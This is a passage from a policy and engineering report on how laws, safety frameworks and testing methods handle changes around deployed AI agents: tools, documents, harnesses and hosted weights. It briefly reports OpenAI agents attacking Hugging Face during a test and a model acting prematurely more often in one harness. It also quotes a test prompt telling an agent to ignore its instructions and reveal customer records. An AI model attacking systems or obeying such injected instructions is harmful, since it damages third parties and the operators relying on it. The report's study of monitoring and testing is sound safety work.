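The rest of the text fits better with counting only changes in the model itself. To decide whether a model passes the threshold, the law counts the computing power used for the original training and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, all of which change the weights. The strongest argument for counting external changes is that a "version" of a model can naturally mean a copy with different tools, which is how the EU's Code uses the word. But California's law does not define the word that way, and a developer could reasonably argue that a model with a new web browser is the same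 version.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's SB 53 framework and the public summary of its EU framework. It explains when OpenAI updates its reports on models subject to the EU Act. It gives no separate criterion for when a model is "substantially modified" under California law, so readers can't tell whether new tools would require a new report under that law.

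### Medical devices and planned changes

American rules for medical devices handle frequent updates another way. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Software that improves every few months would therefore need frequent applications. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application.

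The FDA's guidance for AI devices, completed in December 2024, recommends three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make.
- **Modification protocol.** It explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update, including the scores a new version has to reach.
- **Impact assessment.** It weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

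The FDA's guidance allows plans that extend a device to new sources of the same kind of input, so a plan can cover an external change even when the software's weights stay the same. Suppose a company sells software that finds lung nodules in scans from two brands of scanner. Its plan might allow a third brand if the software finds a minimum share of the nodules in, say, 500 scans from the new machine.

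The FDA's approach resembles the EU's exclusion for planned changes but is stricter. The manufacturer must state in advance both the change and the test that would show it is safe. The FDA then reviews the plan, whereas for most high-risk uses listed in the AI Act's Annex III, including hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. A European provider that described its planned changes vaguely might not hear an objection until something went wrong.

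A plan covers only changes made by the manufacturer, which is the hospital's supplier. If the hospital changes how its staff take the scans, or if its patients become older on average, the plan does not apply because the manufacturer has not modified anything. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure AI devices in real use, and listed changes in patients, clinical practice and data inputs among the things that can affect them.

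### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Developers of the most capable models also have their own safety frameworks, which commit them to tests and safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

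Under Section 3.2, OpenAI's safety framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold not covered by existing safeguards. One example is "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding significant new features. The change must make the existing reports on capabilities and safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

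This clearly includes some operator-made changes. If OpenAI let an existing model control a user's computer, it would be adding a significant new feature, even if the weights stayed the same. But the section describes deployments by OpenAI and doesn't mention changes made by customers. A customer that connects the same model to a bank's payment system changes the model's surroundings just as much.

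The thresholds also refer to tools. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if a "tool-augmented model" can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A model can reach the Critical level in biology if somebody could connect it to equipment and complete the production of a biological threat. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, applied the Critical level for the first time, to Astra. OpenAI concluded that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access".

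OpenAI therefore tries to include the effect of better tools in its first tests. It runs a version of the model that rarely refuses, inside the best harnesses available at the time. If *S* is the set of setups known on the day of the test, the aim is to measure

$$\max_{s \in S} \text{score}(\text{model}, s)$$

A customer who later uses one of these setups should not get more out of the model than the testers did. But people keep inventing new harnesses and tools, so the most that any setup can get out of the model can only stay the same or rise. OpenAI acknowledges this by treating any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do. It also watches for better techniques and reassesses its tests as needed, without a fixed schedule.

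Testing a model in the strongest harness works for capabilities but much less well for behavior. It shows roughly how much damage the model could do, but not how often it would do damage by itself in another setting. The setting can matter a great deal, as it did for the GLM model that acted too early far more often in its maker's harness than in Inspect. To cover such changes, testers would have to find the setting that brings out the worst behavior, which is much harder than finding the strongest harness.

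Some of the safeguards also depend on the model's surroundings. For example, OpenAI might claim that a model can't cause harm because the system's design and restricted permissions leave it no way to act. If somebody widens the permissions, that claim fails even though the model hasn't changed. The framework provides for a review if OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected.

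Changes in the wider world can also loosen the rules. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It has to confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The reasoning, which may be correct, is that a safeguard prevents less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

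### OpenAI's newer documents

OpenAI says its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies relevant parts of the company's general approach to specific legal duties. The framework's rule for updating Model Reports closely follows the EU's Code, but its examples are narrower.

| | EU Code of Practice | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | Capabilities, propensities or affordances, for example through more training, added tools or more computing power | Capabilities, through more training |
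| Changes in use | Material changes in use or in integration into AI systems | Use or integration into OpenAI's own systems that materially increases risk |
| Incidents | Serious incidents and near misses, also with similar models | A serious incident |
| Outdated tests | Developments that undermine the validity of the tests | Not among the examples |
| No six-monthly update if | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |

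The difference in the last row could matter in practice. Suppose OpenAI gave a model access to the live internet and its test scores stayed the same. The exception in the Code would not apply, because the model's affordances would have changed. Under OpenAI's wording, the company could argue that no update was due, because the model's capabilities had not changed. But that wording only gives examples within a general rule that matches the Code's. The unpublished framework that the Code requires OpenAI to show the AI Office may also be more detailed.

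OpenAI has paid more attention to models' surroundings since July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect future models and "the environments in which they operate". Some of its new internal rules already depend on both the model and its tools. For models at least as capable as Sol, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, and for Astra it monitors every use with tools. Before the attack, it did not monitor all runs that used tools.

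OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run continues, and full safety cases in the long term.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) has the most explicit rule about surroundings. It describes three stages: research in sealed environments, use by OpenAI's employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the reviewers judge whether the protections are sufficient for its "capabilities and access". The same weights can therefore need a new review because they will run somewhere else.

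This rule would cover a move from a sealed test network to employees' computers. It is less clear whether it would cover changes within a stage. A public agent could get a new search tool, then a connection to email, then access to payments, all during the release stage. Section 3.2 of the Preparedness Framework might apply to each addition, but only if that addition was significant enough to make the earlier reports inapplicable.

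### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also required tests every three months, to catch progress in fine-tuning and tooling. The second version, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but let improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities accumulate for six months before requiring new tests. Anthropic said it used calendar time because it had no more precise way to estimate the effect of these improvements.

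Google DeepMind had a similar rule. In May 2024 it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Unlike the triggers described so far, a fixed testing schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change. If a supplier had quietly improved a tool in the second month, the tests in the third month might have shown the effect, provided that the testers used the improved tool. The disadvantage is the wait between tests. At Alibaba's pace, a harness would go through about 130 versions in three months. The tests measured dangerous capabilities, so they might not have shown that an agent had become more careless.

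Both companies have since rewritten their rules. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, replaced the fixed testing triggers with Risk Reports on all its relevant models. Anthropic plans to publish these reports every three to six months. They cover threats and safeguards as well as capabilities, so Anthropic could use them to discuss changes in a model's surroundings, but the policy does not make such a change a trigger in itself.

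Google DeepMind's third Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a risk assessment when the company first releases a new frontier model. As at OpenAI, testers give the model scaffolding to approximate the systems people will build with it. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. An added tool might count as a new capability, depending on how Google interprets the rule, but a web page that makes the model less careful would not.

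These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to follow the ones they publish and can fine them if they do not. The choice of trigger is therefore now partly a legal matter, though developers still write the triggers.

### Which changes each instrument reaches

The table shows how the wording of each law and framework applies to the three sources of change. A developer operates its own chat service and also supplies its model to companies that build on it. Regulators have barely begun to apply most of these rules to agents, and a court or regulator could read some of them differently.

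| Instrument | Operator-made | Supplier-made | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, substantial modification | Yes, if unforeseen and it affects compliance or purpose | Yes, on the same conditions, if the supplied part belongs to the system | No, though the provider must monitor performance |
| EU Code of Practice, Model Report updates | Yes, if material to systemic risk and the developer knows of it | Yes, on the same conditions | Yes, if it undermines the tests |
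| Commission's compute test | No | No | No |
| California's SB 53, "substantially modified" | Each developer decides | Each developer decides | Probably not |
| FDA change control plans | Not if the hospital makes the change | Yes, for changes the manufacturer planned and the FDA authorized | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, for significant changes to OpenAI's own deployments | Only through reviews of its tests | Only through reviews of its tests, and another developer's release can loosen safeguards |
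| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes, if integration into OpenAI's systems materially increases risk | Not among the examples | Only after a serious incident |
| OpenAI's stage reviews, 2026 | Yes, when a model moves to a new stage | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 and 2024 | By calendar, for capabilities | By calendar, for capabilities | By calendar, for capabilities |
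| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Possibly, in periodic reports | Possibly, in periodic reports | Possibly, in periodic reports |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | If a later version has meaningful new capabilities | Not named as a trigger | Not named as a trigger |

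## How can anyone tell that an external change has altered an agent?

Many of these rules take effect only after somebody has noticed a change and judged how much it matters. A shop with a refund agent would have to find out whether anything around the agent has changed and whether the agent now behaves differently. Engineers can check a file for changes with little effort and get a definite answer, but measuring behavior takes much more work and gives only a probability.

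*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that no comprehensive framework yet handles random variation across an agent's prompts, models, tools, memory and surroundings. Operators therefore have to combine partial methods. The table shows which changes six of these methods can catch.

| Method | Operator-made | Supplier-made | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of dependencies | Yes, if staff keep the list up to date | Shows only where one could happen | Shows only which kinds of page the agent reads |
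| Pinned versions and hashes | Yes | New schemas and packages, but not code on the supplier's servers | No |
| Frozen documents and pages | Yes | Only in parts that stay live during the test | No, until someone takes a new copy |
| Fixed queries to each tool | Changes to the shop's own tools | Yes, for the properties the queries check | Only if the tool passes on outside content |
| Reruns of behavior tests | Large effects | Large effects, if the tests use the live services | Only on pages the tests open |
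| Monitoring in use | Visible effects, after the fact | Visible effects, after the fact | Visible effects, after the fact |

### Inventories, pinned versions and hashes

An inventory is a list of everything an agent depends on. For the refund agent, it would include the model and its host, the harness version, the instructions, each tool and its supplier, the document collections, the stored notes, the permissions and the websites it may open. Engineers can use the inventory to decide what to check and whom to ask, though it doesn't detect changes by itself. Indirect dependencies are easy to leave out. The hospital in CERRE's example would need to list its ward monitor and also record that the monitor relies on another system's risk scores.

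Engineers who pin a component can use a hash to check that it is still the version they reviewed. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a text or file, and changing a single letter almost always gives a completely different string. When the shop approves a tool, the harness stores the hash of its name, description and parameters. Each time it loads the tool list, it recalculates the hashes and blocks any tool whose hash has changed until someone reviews it.

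This would have flagged the reworded train-ticket tool before the agent read the new description, and it stops a hostile supplier from swapping in new text after approval. It would not have caught the payment company's switch from cents to dollars, which happened on servers where the shop can't hash anything. A hash also doesn't show how much a change matters, since a corrected typo and a new instruction trigger the same alert. Pinned software also misses security fixes until someone approves a newer version.

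### Frozen copies for repeatable tests

Testers can save copies of web pages whose changes they can't control. A frozen test environment contains these copies, along with saved documents, the search index built from those documents, and recorded replies from tools. If testers run an old and a new harness in the same frozen environment, any difference in results comes from the harness or from chance. To measure the effect of the documents, they can keep the harness the same and replace March's documents with June's.

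A frozen copy can't show what has changed since it was made. If the courier redesigns its tracking page in May, an agent that misreads the new page will still pass every test on the March copy. Recorded tool replies cover only the calls the testers recorded, so a test may stop when the agent makes a different call. The shop therefore needs to make new copies from time to time and should keep the old ones for comparison.

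### Fixed queries to each tool

An engineer can detect a change in the meaning of a tool's results by repeatedly sending it the same queries and comparing the answers. tianpan.co's *Tool Behavior Drift*, a post on a personal blog, recommends 10 to 50 queries per tool, each with a known and stable answer. The engineer runs them on a schedule and gets an alert when the answers differ from the baseline by more than they normally vary. The harness can then switch the agent to another tool. The post gives examples of changes that leave the schema intact: a search tool might start to favor recent results over relevant ones, a calendar might round 14:07 to 14:00, or a call that creates a record might begin to send an email as well.

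The shop could use a trial refund as such a query. Every morning it would send the amount 100, in cents, to refund $1 to its own card. After the switch to dollars, the bank record would show $100, even if nobody had announced the change.

This method works best for questions whose answers stay the same. The right answer to a question about a parcel changes every day, and nobody can safely test a tool that deletes records by using it on real ones. tianpan.co gives no measurements of how many changes such queries catch.

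### Rerunning a behavior test suite

A behavior test suite checks the agent's choices as well as its tools. A July 2026 guide from the software company Red Hat describes a simple one. Developers write down questions, the tools the agent should call for each, and words the answer should contain. Neither a greeting nor a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and show all customer records should trigger a tool.

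The test software sends each question to the live agent eight times by default, because the agent may choose different tools on different runs. With a threshold of 85%, seven correct runs out of eight are enough to pass. Red Hat recommends running the suite every night. Ordinary unit tests can't replace it because they use canned replies instead of the model, so they can't detect a change in the model's decisions.

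Eight runs can reveal a large drop but not a small one. The table gives the binomial probability that an agent passes the test for one question on one night.

| How often the agent really chooses correctly | Chance of at least 7 correct runs out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 94% |
| 85% | 66% |
| 70% | 26% |

An agent that fell from 95% to 70% would still pass about one night in four, but its chance of passing three nights in a row would be less than 2%. An agent exactly at the threshold would fail about a third of the time even if nothing had changed. Red Hat therefore suggests setting thresholds 5 to 10% below the target at first.

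Red Hat also advises against such suites while an agent's tools change every week, because the expected answers go out of date too quickly. If a supplier merged its price tool into its search tool, for example, the test could fail even though the agent had done its job. The method would therefore be least useful to operators whose tools change often, who also need to retest most.

### Monitoring in use

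Tests cover only situations that somebody thought of. The shop can also record what the agent does for real customers and catch effects that nobody predicted, whatever caused them. A jump in the average refund from $50 to $5,000 would be obvious within a day, but the shop would already have paid some of those refunds.

Slower effects are harder to see. Refunds rise after the holidays even if the agent is the same, and a customer who wrongly gets a refund may not complain. Anthropic says teams that have no tests and depend on user complaints can't distinguish a real decline from noise. Its own Claude Code team started with feedback from employees and users, then added tests for narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, and later for more complex ones such as over-engineering.

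### Why two runs of the same agent differ

Suppose the shop's test score falls from 90% to 87% after an update. The update may have had nothing to do with it.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much an agent's score varies when nothing changes. The researchers tested three open models in two harnesses, each at two settings of randomness, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

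Half of the combinations used temperature 0, at which the software always picks the most probable token. In theory every run should be identical, but the scores varied just as much. Servers may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling, and because computers round their results, this slightly changes the probabilities. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 matched for 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file, put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the bug.

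Results on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on real business software, one model's scores on the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 over three runs, although the researchers reset the software to the same state before each run. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) attributes such variation to ambiguous tasks, random sampling, tool errors and delays in the surroundings.

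The test servers can also affect an agent's score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks scored 6 points higher with unlimited server resources than under strict limits. Part of the gain came from fewer crashes, but the extra memory also let the agent try approaches that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large packages. Anthropic's staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, though they have not measured this, and they recommend running tests at several times and on several days. A shop that tests the old version on Monday morning and the new one on Friday night may mistake a difference in the servers for a difference between the versions. Alternating between the two versions would reduce that risk.

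Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference on their benchmark typically takes about 9 full runs of each version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. At 500 tasks per run, that means about 4,500 or 18,000 attempts per version. Their harnesses never shortened the conversation, so agents whose harnesses do may vary even more between runs.

### How many runs it takes to detect a rare mistake

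Unsafe actions are usually much rarer than failed coding tasks, and it takes many runs to count rare events. Suppose the refund agent pays before checking the order in 2% of cases, and an update raises this to 4%. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates, the number of runs needed on each side is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

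The value $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the two rates are really equal. This is the significance level. The value $z_\beta = 0.84$ gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, which is its power. With these numbers,

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2 \times (0.0196 + 0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

The shop needs about 1,140 runs of each version, and should expect about 23 unsafe actions from the old one and 46 from the new one. With only 100 runs of each, it would expect 2 and 4, a difference that often arises by chance.

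The shop might instead test only the new version and find no unsafe actions in 300 runs. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0099. The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, but it has not shown that the rate is zero. An agent that takes an unsafe action in one of every 150 cases has a 13% chance of passing this test. If the shop handled 10,000 refunds a month, that agent would take about 67 unsafe actions a month. Lowering the limit from 1% to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs with no unsafe actions.

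Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real cases. Repeating one question 300 times gives little information about how the agent answers other questions.

### Testing after every change

If each of the five channels changed once a month, testing all sixty new versions a year would take 68,400 runs, or 1,140 per version. At 10 cents a run, that would cost about $6,800. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex run with a leading model costs $5 to $15, which would raise the total to between $342,000 and just over $1 million. Even if none of the sixty changes had any effect, tests at the 5% level would raise about three false alarms a year.

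Small effects would still go undetected. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% takes about 80,000 runs of each version, yet seven such 10% increases in a row would almost double the rate. A shop that compares each version only with the previous one might never notice, so it should also compare new versions with the one it originally approved.

Testers need fewer runs if they choose cases in which the agent is more likely to go wrong. If an update raises the rate of unsafe actions on such cases from 20% to 40%, about 80 runs before the update and 80 after it are enough to detect the increase. The result would show that the agent has changed, but not how often the change would affect real customers.

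Testers can also stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Bhardwaj uses a sequential test invented by the statistician Abraham Wald. To decide whether the unsafe rate is still 2% or has risen to 4%, the tester starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every run:

1. An unsafe action doubles the ratio, because it is twice as likely at 4% as at 2%.
2. A safe run multiplies the ratio by about 0.98, which is 0.96 divided by 0.98.
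3. If the ratio reaches 16, the tester stops and concludes that the rate is 4%. If it falls to 0.21, the tester stops and concludes that it is 2%.

These limits keep false alarms to about 5% and missed increases to about 20%. The test would stop after 76 runs if all of them were safe. On average, it would take roughly 210 to 240 runs, if the shop already knew the old rate well. In Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models and three scenarios, sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78%.

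Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests with too few runs to separate a real change from noise. Many quick tests after an update would get this verdict. The shop could use simple checks, such as hashes and fixed queries, to decide when to run a large test, but a change that these checks missed would not trigger one.

### Checking that the weights are the same

All these comparisons assume the weights haven't changed, but a shop that rents its model can't inspect them. If the agent behaves differently, the cause could be an edited document or a different model under the same name. A host can save money by substituting a smaller model or a quantized copy, which stores the weights less precisely to use less memory.

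*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outsiders can detect that a host has substituted a different model. Programs trained to recognize models by their writing were right only about half the time when distinguishing a model from its quantized copy, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name doesn't help much, because the host can instruct it to give another one. A dishonest host could also recognize well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identifies 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers. Its audit of three found signs that some were not running the models they claimed.

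Testers can do much better if they have a trusted copy of the weights, as they can for open models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares a hosted model's answers with those of an authentic copy that the tester runs. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) has the host and the tester use the same random seed, so the trusted copy should choose almost the same tokens as the hosted model. More than 98% matched in the paper's tests, and the method identified a heavily quantized model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. *DiFR* also mentions a check of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some hosts' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to the reference in how they called tools. That difference would matter a great deal to an agent.

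Outsiders have no copy of a closed model to compare with, but they can compare the service with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, each an address at which a host offers a particular model. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. An hourly check costs 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but it works only if the host reveals the probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned them.

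*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes without token probabilities. The method uses inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely reply. At temperature 0, such an input sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, but even a tiny change in the model can break the tie, so that the same token comes back every time. To find these inputs, the researchers send random texts three times each and keep those that get varying replies. Their method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones that use only the output text, and they tried it on 131 endpoints.

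Neither kind of monitoring can distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new serving software, so some of the 37 suspected changes may not have involved new weights. An alarm also doesn't show whether an agent built on the model has become less safe.

### Who learns of a supplier's change

The supplier usually learns of a change first, and its customers may never hear of it. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the hosts to confirm earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. A large customer with a contract might have learned more.

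Even the supplier sometimes learns of a change late. Anthropic needed weeks in 2025 to trace faults in how it served its models. That year, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an altered system prompt three times on the social network X. Chauvin and colleagues report that two of these incidents were attributed to rogue employees and one to a faulty update.

Whether a supplier must give notice of a change depends on the law, the contract and the technology. The notices in the Model Context Protocol cover changes to the list of tools but not to what a tool's values mean. The EU AI Act's rule on written agreements with suppliers would not normally apply to a refund agent. Unless another law or the supplier's terms require notice, the shop has to negotiate for it, which is hardly possible with volunteers who maintain a free tool.

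A useful contract would cover changes in meaning as well as changes to the schema. In an example from tianpan.co, a search company promises better "freshness signals" in its release notes. That may be accurate, but it wouldn't tell a customer that its agent will now give different answers. The contract should also require the provider to keep the old version running until the shop has finished testing the new one, since the shop can't run 1,140 tests on a version that has been withdrawn. No contract binds a stranger who edits a web page, so the shop can learn of open-world changes only through its own tests and records.

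## Should an external change count as a change to the assured system?

An operator who learns of an external change has to decide whether the old safety evidence still holds. If the change counts as a change to the assured system, somebody has to review it and perhaps repeat some of the tests. If it doesn't count, the agent keeps running on the approval it already has. Laws and company frameworks draw this line in different places, and engineers and researchers disagree about where it belongs. Most positions come close to one of four rules:

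- Under the model-only rule, a change counts only if it alters the weights.
- Under the every-change rule, any change to the tools, data, software or surroundings counts.
- Under the envelope rule, a change counts only if it takes the system outside a range of conditions that the operator declared in advance.
- With runtime limits, nobody classifies changes. Software enforces limits on the agent whatever has changed.

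### A claims agent and six events

A hypothetical insurer uses an agent to handle home-insurance claims for water damage. The agent reads the claim, searches a collection of policy documents and sends the damaged floor area to another company's tool, which returns a repair estimate. The insurer's payment system lets the agent pay up to $2,000 by itself, and staff decide anything larger. The policies cover sudden leaks but not slow ones. To tell them apart, the agent cites a plumbing association's web page, which the insurer's software copies every night. The agent has no other access to the internet.

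Before launch, the insurer tried the agent on 1,000 past claims, and it wrongly paid five of them, or 0.5%. The insurer had decided to accept at most 1%. Six things then happen over the following months:

1. The estimating company adds an optional field for the age of the floor and mentions it in the tool's description.
2. The same company switches the tool from square feet to square meters without telling anyone.
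3. Staff add 200 documents to the policy collection.
4. The plumbing association rewrites its page and drops the passage on the signs of a slow leak.
5. Engineers install a new release of the harness, which shortens old tool results sooner.
6. A manager switches on internet access so that the agent can look up the price of materials.

None of these events touches the weights.

### Counting only changes to the model

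People can only assure something that stays the same long enough to test. Weights come in definite versions that one company controls, while tools, documents and web pages belong to many people and keep changing. A developer with thousands of customers can't reassess its model whenever one of them adds a document, and CERRE points out that even a developer with few customers may know little about how they use its system. Under the model-only rule, the developer tests the weights as harshly as it can, and each customer looks after its own surroundings.

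The rule would also make it clear whom to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reject the idea that safety belongs to the model, but they say it is appealing because a company would then be liable when its model's safety guarantees failed and not otherwise.

Few people defend a strict rule that only changes to the model count, although the European Commission's compute test for modified models works this way. *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues more modestly that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that safety is not a model property, allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. If a model refused to produce such images in every context, changing its tools or documents would not affect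 the claim that it refuses.

Few safety properties hold in every context. Llama's answers contained the harmful content ten times as often when the researchers replaced one article with another. Someone who thinks external changes shouldn't count could reply that developers should claim only what survives the worst surroundings they can construct. That approach, like OpenAI's tests in the strongest harness, suits claims about abilities better than claims about mistakes. The insurer's claim is about mistakes, which depend on the estimate, the documents and the page about leaks. Someone who reviewed only the weights would find nothing wrong after any of the six events.

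### Counting every change

The case for counting every external change starts from an older idea in engineering. *System safety engineering* (2014), a discussion of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, quotes her view that "Safety is a system property, not a component property". Accidents often happen even when every part works as its designers intended.

Leveson's paper on accident models describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor and the computer had only begun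 to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere. Testing the software again would have shown that it met its specification.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. A phishing email can look like any other email, because the harmful part is the page it links to. A model that writes the email has no access to that page, so it lacks the information to decide whether to refuse. The insurer's model also lacks the information it needs when the tool returns an estimate ten times too high and nothing in the context shows the error.

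If safety is a property of a system together with its surroundings, then evidence gathered in the old surroundings is, strictly speaking, about a different system. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026), which proposes a formal way to combine different kinds of test results, applies this reasoning to deployments and transfers no evidence from one to another. If every external change created a new deployment, the insurer would have no evidence about the current one immediately after each of the six events.

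Leveson, Narayanan and Kapoor supply the premise of the every-change rule, but they don't argue that each change needs a new approval. Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse and think their argument applies less strongly to failures such as accidents. Leveson recommends identifying the assumptions behind a design and watching for signs that they no longer hold, which is closer to monitoring than to approval.

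The obvious objection is the amount of work, since an agent's surroundings can change every day and thorough retesting takes thousands of runs. Defenders can answer that a change may count without requiring a full retest. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, place the right response somewhere between doing nothing and rewriting the whole safety case, and ask engineers to justify where they place it. Their method draws the safety case as a network in which lines connect each claim to its evidence and to the conditions it assumes. Engineers then handle a change in two phases:

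1. In the damage phase, they put a cross on whatever the change has called into question, such as a test result or an assumption, and follow the lines to every claim that depends on it.
2. In the recovery phase, they repair those claims with new evidence, a new argument or a change to the system. A repair can damage another part of the network, so they may have to go round again.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a later method, ReASSURE, that finds the parts of an assurance case affected by an update and uses cost labels to decide which evidence to regenerate first.

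This means the every-change rule takes much less work wherever engineers know what depends on what. The switch to square meters would cast doubt on the insurer's evidence about payments but not on its evidence about, say, data storage. With a language model, though, engineers often don't know the dependencies. The new description of the estimating tool enters the same context as everything else, and in the train-ticket case a small rewording changed the agent's whole sequence of calls. The insurer's engineers would have to run a test, rather than consult a diagram, to find out whether the agent will now start asking every customer how old the floor is and delay claims from those who don't know.

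### Counting only changes outside a declared envelope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and the scope in which the case holds. Under the envelope rule, the existing evidence holds and nobody has to act until a change takes the system outside that scope. The operator then needs new evidence. European product rules roughly follow this idea, and CERRE uses the word "envelope" for what the first risk assessment covered.

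The rule lets companies update their systems often and know in advance which updates need a review. The insurer might declare an envelope that allows new optional fields in existing tools, up to 500 more documents approved by its lawyers, and minor harness releases. The envelope would require areas in square feet and exclude internet access.

A wide envelope is much easier to declare than to test. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Gallina, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) discusses convoys of vehicles and fleets of robots that reconfigure themselves by combining services, and concludes that there are too many combinations to assure all of them during design. The insurer's case is smaller but has the same problem. Three harness releases, four versions of the tool and ten states of the document collection already make 120 combinations.

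The insurer could answer by drawing a combination at random for each test run. This gives honest evidence about the average over the envelope, but it can hide a bad corner. Suppose the agent makes a wrong payment half the time in one of the 120 combinations and never in the others. The chance that 300 random runs show no wrong payment is

$$\left(1 - \frac{0.5}{120}\right)^{300} \approx 0.29$$

The average rate is only about 0.4%, which the insurer would accept. But if the insurer happens to use the bad combination in May, half of that month's payments could be wrong.

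Somebody also has to check whether the system still meets the conditions it was assured under. Software can do this for anything with a version number. In *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026), the harness writes a contract for each run that fixes the versions of the policy, the model, the tool registry and the data snapshot, among other things. If the system rejects a run at this stage, the run has no outside effect. But the switch to square meters has no version number, and a condition like "documents approved by our lawyers" describes where a text came from, not how it will affect the agent. The 200 new documents can all satisfy that condition and still push the exclusion for slow leaks out of the search results.

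### Enforcing limits while the agent runs

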